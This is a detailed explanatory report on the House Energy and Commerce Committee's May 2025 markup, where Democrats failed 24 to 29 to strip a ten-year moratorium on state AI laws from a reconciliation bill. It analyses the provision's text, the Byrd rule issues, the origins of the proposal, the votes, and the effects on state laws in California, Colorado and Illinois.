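# House Energy and Commerce Democrats against the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, May 2025

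## The proposed ten-year ban and how it reached the committee

In May 2025, Republicans on the US House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the committee's chairman, released the text, and Jay Obernolte of California became the ban's main defender. Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, the ranking member (senior Democrat) of the subcommittee that handles consumer protection, attacked the ban the day before the committee met. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the full committee's ranking member, moved to delete it and lost 24 to 29.

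Congress had passed no general law on how companies may build or use AI, and states had started to write their own. Colorado enacted the first comprehensive one in May 2024. The technology-policy analyst Adam Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, counted more than 900 AI-related bills by the end of March 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. Far fewer became law. Lawyers at the firm Covington reported on their blog, Inside Global Tech, that states had enacted dozens of AI laws in 2024 and 2025. Republicans and technology companies called the result a patchwork and wanted federal law to override state law, which is known as preemption. The moratorium was an unusual form of preemption because it would have set state rules aside without creating federal ones.

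### A budget bill as the vehicle

Most contested bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Reconciliation is a procedure for changing spending and taxes. Its rules limit debate, so a simple majority can pass the bill. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2025, enough to pass a reconciliation bill without Democratic votes. Tori Gorman (2025), in *The Reconciliation Process*, counted 23 reconciliation bills enacted since 1980.

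The procedure starts with a budget resolution, in which the two chambers instruct committees to meet set budget targets by changing the laws they oversee. The House agreed to the 2025 resolution on 10 April. The resolution required Energy and Commerce to cut the deficit by at least $880 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2034. The committee's Republicans responded with four texts, on energy, the environment, communications and health. *Full Committee Markup on May 13, 2025* (2025), a memorandum from the committee's majority staff to members, announced that at 2 p.m. that day the committee would hold a markup, the session at which it debates, amends and votes on a bill's text.

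The AI provision added $500 million in spending, when the committee was supposed to reduce the deficit by $880 billion. The added spending equaled about 0.06 percent of that target. The provision was in Subtitle C, the communications text, after a section that required the government to auction licenses for at least 600 megahertz of radio spectrum. The committee voted on the subtitle as a unit, so a member who supported the auctions but opposed the ban could separate the two only by amendment.

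### Section 43201, part by part

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025) sets out the AI provision in four subsections. Under subsection (a), the Department of Commerce would have received $500 million, available until 30 September 2035, to modernize and secure federal computer systems with commercial AI and automation. But subsection (b) limited the money to uses "within the Department of Commerce". The department could replace old business systems with AI and automated decision systems, adopt AI models that made it more efficient, and improve its cybersecurity.

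Subsection (c) contained the moratorium. For ten years from enactment, no state or "political subdivision thereof may enforce any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Political subdivisions include counties and cities, so the ban would have covered local ordinances too. Because it applied to enforcement, states could have kept their existing AI laws and passed new ones, but they could not have enforced either for ten years.

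The ban's scope depended on the definitions in subsection (d), which took the meaning of "artificial intelligence" from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. An AI system was any software, hardware, tool or utility that operated "in whole or in part" using AI, so a product with a single AI feature counted. The broadest term was "automated decision system", which meant any computation built on AI, machine learning, data analytics or "statistical modeling" whose output, such as a score, a classification or a recommendation, served to "materially influence or replace human decision making". Because this definition included statistical modeling, which is much older than anything most people would call AI, it covered a conventional credit score calculated by regression on past loans.

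A "rule of construction" inside subsection (c) then took some laws back out of the ban:

- A state could enforce a law whose "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI or make it easier to deploy, or to streamline licensing, zoning, procurement and similar procedures so that AI spread faster.
- It could enforce requirements that federal law imposes, and requirements in a generally applicable law that treats AI in the same manner as other systems with comparable functions.
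- It could charge a fee or demand a bond, provided the amount was reasonable and cost-based and comparable non-AI systems faced the same terms.

The exception for general laws largely determined which state laws the ban would spare. A fraud statute that applies whether a person or a chatbot wrote the fraudulent letter would qualify, but a law requiring audits only of AI hiring tools would not. In *Policy analysis*, an early reading for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan concluded that the drafters were targeting rules that single out AI. On that reading, the ban might have spared civil rights, consumer protection and privacy laws, as long as they treated a harm the same way with or without AI. Zweifel-Keegan also warned that the language "takes some effort to parse".

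The comparison had to be with systems that were neither AI nor automated decision systems. If a state regulated every score that landlords use to screen tenants, whether a neural network or a plain statistical formula produced it, both tools would be automated decision systems under subsection (d). The state would then have had to point to another kind of system that did the same job and was regulated in the same manner, and there may not be one.

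The bill also left unclear whether a law had to meet all of the exceptions or only one to escape the ban. It listed four items, two of them for laws that promote AI, with "and" before the last. If a law had to meet all four, hardly any would qualify, because laws such as fraud statutes are not passed primarily to promote AI. If one was enough, the last item would protect every law that imposes no fee or bond, which is most of them, and the ban would have covered little. Analysts at the time read the items as alternatives, though presumably no drafter meant the last one to be sufficient on its own.

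Some accounts of the provision omit its exceptions, probably because the House Energy and Commerce Committee staff's memorandum compressed subsection (c) into one sentence that does not mention them. Justin Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, quoted that sentence as the provision's wording. So did Alvin Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, a law-journal article that describes the ban as shutting out state laws "regardless of alignment or aim". The provision was broad, but a law's aim did matter, because a state could have enforced a law meant to speed up AI.

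### The Byrd rule and the $500 million

House rules did not prevent members from attaching a ban on state laws to a budget bill, but the Senate's Byrd rule was an obstacle because it lets senators strike "extraneous" matter from reconciliation bills. Robert Byrd of West Virginia proposed the rule in 1985, complaining of 122 extraneous items in a single bill.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate’s Byrd Rule* (2025) lists six kinds of extraneous matter, two of which were relevant to the moratorium. A provision is extraneous if it changes neither federal spending nor revenue, unless it alters the "terms and conditions" on which the government spends or collects money. It is also extraneous if its budget effect is "merely incidental" to its effect on policy. Any senator may object, and the presiding officer then rules with advice from the Senate parliamentarian. If the objection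 succeeds, the provision is struck and the rest of the bill proceeds. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, which in 2025 meant at least seven from outside the Republican majority.

A ban on enforcing state AI laws does not by itself spend or raise money, so Zweifel-Keegan thought the drafters had deliberately put it in the same section as the appropriation. The bill does not explain the connection, but the argument would be roughly that a patchwork of state laws slows the spread of commercial AI, which the Commerce Department would be buying with its $500 million. The department therefore could not modernize efficiently while those laws were in force. Zweifel-Keegan predicted that critics would find this contrived. Obernolte still used the argument at the markup, saying the moratorium was needed to "safeguard" the money, as Inside Global Tech reported. His statement is strong but not conclusive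 evidence of why the two provisions were put together.

The argument seemed less likely to work in the Senate. The "merely incidental" test compares a provision's budgetary effect with its policy effect, and provisions involving large sums have failed it. In 2015 the parliamentarian advised that senators could not use reconciliation to repeal the requirement to carry health insurance. Together with a related repeal, the change would have saved about $147 billion over ten years, but those savings were small next to the effect of ending a mandate that covered 270 million people. By comparison, $500 million is a small sum to justify a ban on AI laws in fifty states.

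The text as introduced seemed no more likely to qualify through the "terms and conditions" route. According to the Congressional Research Service, a condition clearly qualifies when deleting it would change the projected spending. Nothing in subsection (c) tied the ban to the appropriation. The ban would have bound every state even if the department spent nothing, and removing it would not have stopped the department from spending the full amount. The bipartisan National Conference of State Legislatures raised the Byrd rule in a letter to the committee on the day the markup opened, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition*. Senate Republicans later changed how the ban was connected to the funding.

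### From a "learning period" to bill text

The idea dated from May 2024, when Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period" during which Congress would hold off new AI regulation. Companies could experiment while officials learned which problems deserved a rule. Thierer wanted the pause to block any new general-purpose AI regulator, licensing schemes, open-ended liability for algorithms, and state laws that interfered with a national market. Existing civil rights, consumer protection and similar laws would have stayed in force.

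The model for the proposed moratorium was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states and localities from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce. A September piece in The Washington Times (2024) made the same comparison in arguing for overriding California's AI rules. The act began as a three-year moratorium and Congress made it permanent in 2016, so a pause of this kind can survive politically and need not end. The act fits less well as a legal precedent, because taxes on online sales are closely tied to interstate commerce, which Congress has the power to regulate. Zweifel-Keegan judged that the connection is "almost certainly more attenuated" for state AI rules.

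On 3 April 2025 Thierer took the proposal to Guthrie's committee in a letter responding to a request for comments from its working group on data privacy. He preferred full preemption, but thought Congress might not manage to agree on what a federal framework should contain. He presented the moratorium as a second-best option that didn't require such agreement. The letter also quoted Guthrie's recent warning that the United States must not "regulate like Europe or California regulates".

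Five weeks later the phrase came up at a Senate hearing. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, held the hearing on 8 May with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave. According to the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz opened by praising the "10-year Internet tax moratorium" of 1998, which originally had a three-year term, and promised a bill to "prevent needless state overregulation". At the end he asked the four executives whether they would support a "10-year learning period on states issuing comprehensive AI regulation", or else some form of federal preemption.

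"I'm not sure what a 10-year learning period means," Altman answered, adding that "one federal approach focused on light touch and even playing field sounds great". The others agreed, Hendrix reported. Cristiano Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, noted that Altman and some other industry leaders had markedly shifted their posture and now pressed lawmakers for a hands-off approach. Altman had endorsed a single federal approach, but the House text did not contain one. The exchange is good evidence that the companies wanted relief from differing state laws, but weaker evidence that they had asked for a moratorium.

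On 9 May Thierer and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier made the case again in the legal and policy outlet Lawfare, quoting Obernolte's view that AI is "very clearly an interstate commerce issue". Guthrie released the bill text two days later. Zweifel-Keegan inferred that Republicans in the two chambers had been coordinating, which is hard to doubt given that the House text came three days after Cruz's question. When a reporter asked Cruz about this on 14 May, he said only that there were "ongoing discussions".

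Guthrie told Privacy Daily the same day that the language came from Obernolte and members of the House AI task force. The task force had 12 members from each party, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). Obernolte co-chaired it with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Its December 2024 report had 253 pages and 89 recommendations, according to Iyer and Hendrix's *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (2024). The task force also considered state law. A later U.S. House of Representatives hearing record includes an excerpt of its work under the heading "Federal Preemption of State Law".

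Guthrie's remark credited members of the task force, not its report, so it does not make the moratorium a bipartisan product. In the podcast episode *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI's Report* (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2024), Thierer's main complaint was that the report did too little about the patchwork of state AI laws, which suggests that the task force had not recommended a moratorium.

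The text also went further than Thierer's original plan. Thierer had asked for a pause on new state and federal rules. Section 43201 covered existing state laws too, but it left federal agencies free to regulate. Thierer's R Street Institute proposal did not specify a number of years. He also anticipated exemptions, which the committee's text did not include, for fields that states have traditionally run, such as education, insurance and law enforcement.

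Guthrie published the proposal on Sunday, 11 May. The file is time-stamped 3 p.m., which left at most 47 hours before the markup was due to begin.

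## The markup of 13 and 14 May 2025

The committee met at 2 p.m. on Tuesday, 13 May, and adjourned at 4:17 p.m. on Wednesday. Democrats had planned for a long session. "We have to fight all night," Pallone said on Monday, as Andres Picon reported in *Dems gird for record-breaking Energy and Commerce markup* (2025). Republicans had the votes to reject every change the Democrats proposed, but each amendment gave members another chance to speak and to demand a recorded vote. Enough amendments could have broken the committee's record of 27 hours, set in 2017 during a debate on the Affordable Care Act. The session, including two breaks of about an hour each, ended less than an hour short of that record.

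The Democrats' main concern was Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Pallone's prepared opening statement, published by the committee's Democrats as *Pallone at Committee Markup* (2025), is entirely about Medicaid and health coverage and does not mention AI. Guthrie, in a few sentences on modernizing the Commerce Department, promised "guardrails that protect against state level AI laws", according to *House Energy and Commerce Full Committee Reconciliation Markup* (2025), a record of the session by the lobbying firm Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid. After the opening statements, Pallone moved to adjourn before the committee had taken up any of its four texts. The motion failed 24 to 29.

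The energy and environment texts came first. Democrats offered three amendments to each and lost them all, and the committee approved both texts 29 to 24. The committee then took up Subtitle C, the communications text that contained the moratorium. According to Jericho Casper (2025) in *House Commerce Advances $88 Billion Spectrum Auction Plan, Turning Back Amendments*, it passed at nearly 1 a.m. after roughly three hours. The debate must therefore have begun at about 10 p.m.

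### Five amendments to Subtitle C

Three Democrats opened the discussion, talking mostly about spectrum. Pallone complained that Republicans had abandoned years of bipartisan work and would spend an estimated $88 billion in auction revenue on tax cuts instead of emergency communications. Doris Matsui of California, the senior Democrat on the communications subcommittee, called the bill a "cash grab". According to Casper, she also worried about a radio band that the military shares with schools, small internet providers and others, and objected that members had had only 36 hours to read the text. Robin Kelly of Illinois made similar points about the money, then raised the moratorium, which she said would let Big Tech deploy dangerous technologies nationwide. The rest of this account comes from *Markup of Budget Reconciliation Text* (2025), a summary of the Subtitle C debate. Kountoupes Denham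 Carr & Reid merged Matsui's and Kelly's remarks into one entry that includes concerns about the AI section, so Matsui may have mentioned it at this stage too.

Democrats then called up five amendments, in this order:

| Label | Sponsor | Aim | Vote (yes–no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMM_4 | Troy Carter, Louisiana | Spend auction revenue on modernizing 911 emergency call systems | 24–28 |
| COMM_9 | Yvette Clarke, New York | Spend auction revenue on a program to make broadband affordable | 24–29 |
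| COMM_8 | Doris Matsui, California | Delay the auctions until cabinet secretaries and other appointees had cybersecurity training | 24–29 |
| COMM_13 | Jennifer McClellan, Virginia | Keep auction revenue from benefiting businesses in which officials or their families hold a stake | 24–29 |
| COMM_19 | Frank Pallone, New Jersey | Remove the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | 24–29 |

Only the last of these amendments targeted the moratorium; the other four would have left it unchanged. Carter wanted up to $14.8 billion for 911 systems, and Clarke wanted 10 percent of the auction proceeds for broadband subsidies, according to Communications Daily's *Guthrie Open to Senate Talks as House Commerce Advances Spectrum Reconciliation Bill* (2025). Clarke's share would have been about $8.8 billion if the auctions had raised the projected $88 billion. Matsui's amendment followed reports that senior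 officials had used the messaging app Signal for government business. McClellan cited Elon Musk and his satellite internet service Starlink as an example of the conflicts of interest she had in mind.

Schakowsky, who had attacked the moratorium the day before, spoke for Pallone's amendment but did not offer one of her own.

Democrats had probably prepared other amendments to Subtitle C and chose not to use them. The labels in the table go up to 19, and the five amendments have numbers between 88 and 103 in the House's online document store, which leaves eleven numbers in that range for other documents. The gap is much wider for the health text, where the numbers reach 221 but Democrats offered 21 amendments. Neither summary of the session describes an amendment that a member filed but never called up. One of the unused amendments may therefore have dealt with AI, perhaps by shortening or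 narrowing the moratorium, but no member put such a compromise to a vote.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025), an action sheet posted by the Democrats, is incomplete. It lists only three amendments to Subtitle C, omitting Carter's and Matsui's, and numbers Pallone's as the third when it was the fifth. It also prints one of the energy votes backwards, as a defeat by 29 to 24. However, its figures for the Pallone amendment agree with every other account.

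The missing votes took place. The sheet links to roll calls numbered up to 38 but skips 1, 10, 12 and 22. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Roll Call Vote # 12* (2025) is the official tally on Matsui's amendment. Number 10 falls where Carter's vote belongs, just before Clarke's. Number 1 is almost certainly Pallone's motion to adjourn, because that motion preceded every amendment. Number 22 came during the health debate and is harder to identify. It may have been another motion to adjourn, since Casper reported that Pallone tried to adjourn several times.

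The accounts also differ slightly on the count for Carter's amendment. Casper reported 24 to 29 for each of the first four amendments, while both summaries and Communications Daily have 24 to 28 for Carter's. The lower figure is more likely right, since three accounts agree on it and Casper gave one total for all four votes.

### Who spoke on the Pallone amendment

Fifteen of the committee's 24 Democrats spoke for the amendment:

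- **California:** Doris Matsui, Scott Peters and Raul Ruiz
- **New York:** Yvette Clarke, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Paul Tonko
- **Florida:** Kathy Castor and Darren Soto
- **New Jersey:** Frank Pallone and Rob Menendez
- **Other states:** Lizzie Fletcher of Texas, Jennifer McClellan of Virginia, Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, Kim Schrier of Washington and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts

Two Republicans, Obernolte and Laurel Lee of Florida, spoke against it. Richard Hudson of North Carolina, who chaired the communications subcommittee, had replied for the Republicans on the other four amendments, with help from two colleagues on Clarke's.

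Both summaries give the same seventeen names, so the list of speakers is fairly reliable, but it may not be complete. Privacy Daily quoted Guthrie telling the markup that Congress had to set a national standard for AI, yet neither summary lists him among the speakers on the amendment. He may have said it at another point in the session. Kelly is also missing, though she had been the first Democrat to attack the moratorium clearly that evening.

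No other amendment to Subtitle C drew as many Democratic speakers. Clarke's came closest, with six speakers in one summary and ten in the other. Only Matsui and Menendez spoke for Matsui's. So the moratorium mattered to more of the committee's Democrats than Pallone's opening statement suggests. House committees usually allow each member five minutes on an amendment, so seventeen speakers could have taken up to 85 minutes, nearly half the time the committee spent on Subtitle C.

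### What 24 to 29 means

The Pallone amendment to remove the moratorium failed by 24 votes to 29. Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid recorded the defeat as a party-line vote. Since the committee had 30 Republicans and 24 Democrats, this means all 24 Democrats voted for the amendment, 29 Republicans voted against it, and one Republican did not vote.

That Republican may have been Neal Dunn of Florida. The official tally for Matsui's amendment, two roll calls earlier, lists all 54 members by name, and only Dunn has no vote. But attendance changed during the evening. Two Republicans had missed the vote on Carter's amendment, and one of them was back for Clarke's, so Dunn could have returned before the Pallone vote while someone else stepped out.

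The absence of one Republican did not change the result. Democrats needed three Republicans to change sides to win 27 to 26. If the absent Republican had voted no, the same three switches would have produced a 27 to 27 tie, and an amendment fails on a tie.

Pallone's amendment gave Republicans their only chance in committee to vote against the moratorium separately, and none took it. This is weak evidence that all 29 favored the moratorium, because they were protecting the package from any Democratic change. The committee held roll calls on 31 Democratic amendments over the two days, and none received more than 24 yes votes. Republicans voted the same way on 911 systems, even though Hudson called modernizing them a top priority.

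Democrats also voted yes for different reasons. Peters said that preemption might be appropriate for AI but objected to the length of this moratorium. With his yes vote, he opposed Section 43201(c) as written, so it would be a mistake to count all 24 Democrats as opponents of any federal law that overrides state AI rules.

### The vote on Subtitle C

After the amendment failed, the committee approved all of Subtitle C by 29 to 24 and sent it to the House Budget Committee, which was to combine it with other committees' texts. The vote covered the spectrum auctions and the $500 million for the Commerce Department as well as the moratorium. Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans push for 10 year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reported that the moratorium passed the committee 29 to 24. Axios described the vote more exactly, as one on the communications section.

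The amendment to remove the moratorium failed 24 to 29, and the subtitle containing the moratorium passed 29 to 24. Only the first vote was about AI alone. A Democrat with no view on state AI laws could have voted against the subtitle because of the spectrum money. Judging by the opening discussion, most Democrats would probably have opposed the subtitle even without the moratorium.

A third figure comes from the news outlet The Markup, whose *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025) reported that members voted 30 to 24 for the budget bill that included the moratorium. The action sheet gives 30 to 24 as the vote on the health text, many hours later, and lists no vote on the four texts together. But *House Energy and Commerce passes health section of budget* (2025), from the pharmacists' association NCPA, reported two votes with that result, one on health and then one on the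 entire bill. Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid also gave 30 to 24 for the committee's recommendations as a whole. The Markup's figure may therefore be correct for the package, but it is not the vote on Subtitle C.

### The motion to recess and the health debate

By about 1 a.m., the committee had not started on health, the part of the bill Democrats most wanted to fight. Pallone moved to recess until 9 a.m. The motion failed 24 to 29, and the health debate began at once.

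After the markup, Pallone called it "outrageous" that Republicans had forced the debate to take place while most of the country was asleep. His statement, *Pallone After 26 Hour Markup* (2025), is about Medicaid and, like his opening remarks, does not mention AI. Republicans chose to continue through the night. The House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Markup of 4 Committee Prints, Full Committee* (2025) lists the session for 13 May "and subsequent days as necessary", so the committee could have stopped and resumed in the morning. Democrats were also partly responsible, since they had set out to prolong the session and Pallone had announced an all-night fight in advance.

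The complaint only partly applies to the AI vote. Pallone's amendment was the last one before the committee passed Subtitle C at nearly 1 a.m., so the vote on it must have come late at night, probably after midnight. But the motion to recess came after that vote. If it had succeeded, the health debate would have moved to the daytime, but the committee would already have approved the moratorium.

Health took up the rest of the session, about fourteen hours not counting the lunch break. The action sheet lists 22 amendments to the health text. The committee adopted the first, Guthrie's replacement text, by voice vote, and Soto withdrew another. The committee rejected the remaining 20, all from Democrats, in recorded votes. One of them, from Ocasio-Cortez, failed 23 to 31, so at least one Democrat voted with the Republicans, which did not happen on AI.

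The committee held one vote on the moratorium, compared with the 20 on health. Even if all seventeen speakers on Pallone's amendment used their full five minutes, AI took up about 6 percent of the time the committee sat.

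## The charge of a giveaway to Big Tech, and the replies

On 12 May, the day before the markup, Schakowsky called the moratorium "a giant gift to Big Tech". She said it would let deepfakes spread and allow AI companies to ignore privacy protections and deceive consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Commerce Proposes 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulations* (2025). Guthrie replied that afternoon, accusing critics of a "fear campaign to scare Americans without any of the details".

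Pallone called the moratorium an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech" at the markup, Privacy Daily reported. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts called it "the biggest gift to the tech industry in its history". Her speech, which her office published in full in *Trahan Rips GOP Giveaway to Big Tech Billionaires in Reconciliation Package*, is the fullest single statement of the Democrats' case. Brad Carson, president of the think tank Americans for Responsible Innovation, had also called the provision a "giveaway to Big Tech" on 12 May, according to Insurance Journal's *State AI Regulation Ban Tucked Into Republican Tax, Fiscal Bill* (2025).

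Democrats called the moratorium a giveaway to Big Tech. They said that the industry had asked for it, that Congress would not replace the state laws, and that people would lose protections they already had. They also objected to including it in a bill that cut Medicaid. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

### Whether the industry asked for the ban

Trahan told the committee that "companies including Meta and Google have long asked for it" and that their trade associations had rejoiced. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include both companies, did applaud Guthrie the day after he released the text. It said the more than 1,000 AI bills proposed in the states that year would crush American innovators and weaken them against China.

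It is harder to establish that the companies asked for the moratorium. Insurance Journal reported that technology executives had urged Congress a month earlier to pass a federal AI law that would stop states from writing their own. According to The Markup, Amazon, Google and Meta had lobbied against regulation in both Sacramento and Washington. On 8 May, Altman had also asked senators for a single federal approach. Large companies clearly wanted relief from state rules, but none of this shows that Meta or Google asked Guthrie's committee for, or helped write, a ban with no federal law behind it. Tech Policy Press' *Critical questions for the House Energy and Commerce hearing* also accused the two companies of lobbying relentlessly for what they got, but an accusation by critics does not establish that they requested it. Even NetChoice wanted Congress to follow the moratorium with AI legislation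 based on the House task force's report.

Guthrie credited the language to Obernolte and other task force members, and think tanks had supplied much of the reasoning. Besides Thierer, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics had sent comments to the committee's privacy working group in April, and Broadband Breakfast noted that several elements of the bill echoed them. Stout argued that nobody yet knew which rules AI needed, and that heavy state requirements would leave the market to a few big firms. *Trump’s ‘big, beautiful’ bill could block states from regulating AI* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that the clause surprised people who follow the industry. Their surprise counts slightly against an open campaign for the clause, but not against a quiet one. Guthrie's account and Trahan's could both be partly true, since lawmakers may take up a think tank's idea because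 companies like it.

"Big Tech" was also too narrow a description of who stood to gain. *Energy & Commerce*, the Republican House Majority Whip's page of endorsements for the committee's bill, includes praise for the AI provision from landlords' associations, the National Retail Federation and a small-business council, but nothing from Meta or Google. Landlords had a direct interest. Senator Maria Cantwell's June 2025 memo, *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, listed San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis among the places that had banned using algorithms to set rents. The American Economic Liberties Project's *House Republican Bill Would Block States from Protecting the Public Against AI* (2025) named RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, and the health insurer UnitedHealth Group as beneficiaries alongside the technology companies.

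Republicans answered that small companies suffered most from the patchwork of state laws. Without the moratorium, Obernolte said, "the people we are hurting the worst are the entrepreneurs", according to S&P Global (2025). The argument is that compliance is largely a fixed cost, so a company with ten employees has to read the same laws as Google but has far less revenue to pay for lawyers. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, gave the example of pending bills in New York and Illinois, which together would have required AI developers to meet two sets of reporting rules and undergo regular outside audits. Some Democrats had accepted the premise a year earlier. In a joint letter, Colorado's Governor Polis, Attorney General Weiser and Senate Majority Leader Rodriguez (2024) warned that a multi-state compliance scheme "deters investment and hamstrings small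 technology firms".

This is a good argument for uniform rules, but it doesn't refute the charge of a giveaway. The ban could have helped both large and small companies, since a large one would probably have saved more money in total and a small one more relative to its size. A single federal standard would also solve the problem of differing state laws. The Markup reported that Obernolte also worried that the rules for AI would change every few years with "the winds of political fortune". A temporary ban would have done little to prevent that, because states could have started enforcing their laws again once it expired.

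### Whether Congress would fill the gap

Pallone cited the failure of a 2024 privacy bill as evidence that Congress would not act. Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who then chaired the House committee, had proposed the American Privacy Rights Act. It would have created national privacy rights and, in exchange, overridden most state privacy laws. House Republican leaders objected, and the committee canceled its markup of the bill that June. According to Privacy Daily, Pallone said Republicans had "refused", at the technology industry's request, to move the bill and now wanted to leave states "powerless". Schakowsky made the same connection in her statement of 12 May.

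The bill's failure is on record, but the explanation that Republicans were obeying the industry is Pallone's. He regretted the loss of the bill, which would have overridden state laws, so he did not oppose every form of preemption. In May 2025 he opposed removing the state rules without getting federal ones in return.

Ocasio-Cortez, who had served on the AI task force, said Congress had enacted none of the task force's proposals, and she also blamed lobbying for that. She argued that a moratorium would ensure further inaction. She described suicides linked to chatbots and sexual deepfakes of teenagers, and said states had acted on "protections that Congress refuses to take up". She told the committee that New York legislation requiring chatbots to respond to signs of self-harm "would be wiped out", according to WAMC's *Federal GOP-led measure could block New York from implementing AI regulations*.

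Congress's record mostly supports Ocasio-Cortez. The Markup, citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that four of more than 220 federal AI bills passed in 2024, while states passed more than 130. But she overstated the point about deepfakes. Two weeks before the committee's markup, the House had given final approval to the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them.

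Obernolte said that "Congress needs to get its act together" and that "no one wants this to go on for ten years", according to Hendrix. Guthrie also admitted that Congress had yet to find a bipartisan solution. According to *Markup of Budget Reconciliation Text*, Obernolte told members that the moratorium would apply only until Congress passed a law with federal preemption.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's text set the moratorium at ten years, and no clause ended it sooner. Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid reported a more modest version of Obernolte's remark, that Congress could pass new rules before the ten years were over. This is correct, but Congress can replace any law it has passed. If Congress had done nothing, the states would have had to wait until 2035.

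Ending the ban early would also have been harder than starting it. Reconciliation required only a simple majority in the Senate, but a federal AI law would ordinarily need 60 votes. Companies that face dozens of state laws may support a federal law to be rid of them, but they would have had much less reason to do so once the ban had suspended those laws. Supporters could answer that Congress needed time to write good rules. But Trahan pointed out that Congress had had years to legislate on privacy and children's online safety and had not passed comprehensive laws on either. She asked Republicans what made them so optimistic about AI.

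Congress has set aside state rules before without writing new ones. Frazier and Thierer cited the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. A bipartisan group of Members of the California Legislature (2025) replied to that kind of argument in a letter of 20 May, calling the moratorium "likely unconstitutional". They wrote that Congress may regulate companies itself but may not order states to refrain from regulating. They relied on *Murphy v. NCAA*, the 2018 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. But in the same case, the Court treated the airline law as valid because it gave airlines a right to operate free of certain state rules. A judge would have had to decide whether the moratorium gave AI companies a similar right or only ordered states not to regulate.

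### Four state laws under the ban

Matsui called the moratorium a "slap in the face to American consumers" and pointed to protections her state had passed. The Markup counted more than 20 California laws from the previous year that the moratorium would have stopped the state from enforcing. Trahan said the moratorium was drafted so broadly that it also affected privacy and online safety laws. Supporters such as Frazier and Thierer replied that general laws would still apply to AI. Which side is right depends on the law in question, as four examples show.

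California's training-data law gave developers of generative AI until 1 January 2026 to publish information about the data they had used to build their systems. The ban would have blocked it, because the law applies only to AI and documentation was one of the kinds of requirement that the bill named. Cantwell and the Members of the California Legislature both listed it among the laws at risk.

Colorado's AI Act would have required companies that developed or used high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It covered decisions in education, banking, hiring and healthcare, according to KUNC's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* (2025). Zweifel-Keegan thought that the moratorium targeted just this sort of law and that its exceptions would not have exempted the act.

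But the Colorado act was not due to take effect until February 2026, so it was not yet protecting anyone in May 2025. Colorado later delayed it until 30 June 2026, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), so the original never took effect. The ban would probably have covered the replacement too, because the new law regulates automated decisions. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to give businesses more time than the planned start on 1 January 2027 allows. In both California and Colorado, the ban would have blocked protections that lawmakers had promised but consumers did not yet have.

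States could almost certainly have kept enforcing general laws against deceptive practices under the bill's exception for generally applicable laws. Such a law also hardly counts as one "regulating" AI. The bill did not define that word, but Frazier and Thierer noted that courts often presume Congress did not mean to displace a state's traditional powers unless it clearly said so.

Daniel Pietragallo, a former senior assistant attorney general of Colorado, suggested that states could use such laws to get around the ban. According to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*, he said they might sue over some of the conduct covered by Colorado's AI Act and "leave the words 'automated decision making' out". Such suits would have been only a partial substitute for the act, because a state brings them after a company has misled or mistreated someone,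 whereas the act would have required companies to take precautions.

Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get a person's consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans, and it allows people to sue companies that don't. Zweifel-Keegan left open whether the moratorium would have affected it. Illinois could have argued that the law is about personal data and applies to a fingerprint reader regardless of its software. A company using face recognition would have answered that its product runs on AI, that the law restricts how the product handles data, and that no comparable product without AI faces the same restriction.

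It was also unclear whether the moratorium covered private lawsuits. It applied to enforcement by a "State or political subdivision", but in Illinois private citizens bring most of the suits. The bill listed civil liability among the requirements it restricted, which suggests that the drafters meant to stop private suits as well. Cantwell read the bill as blocking lawsuits by victims of sexual deepfakes.

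Trahan's claim about privacy was partly right. Cantwell, who opposed the moratorium, thought it was unlikely to block whole privacy laws. But it would have blocked their provisions on automated decisions, such as the right to opt out of profiling, which she found in 17 states. Frazier and Thierer, who supported the moratorium, also expected general privacy laws to survive and provisions aimed at AI to be at risk. They advised states to write broader laws, such as an anti-discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending". That advice would probably have failed, because the moratorium explicitly covered automated decision systems.

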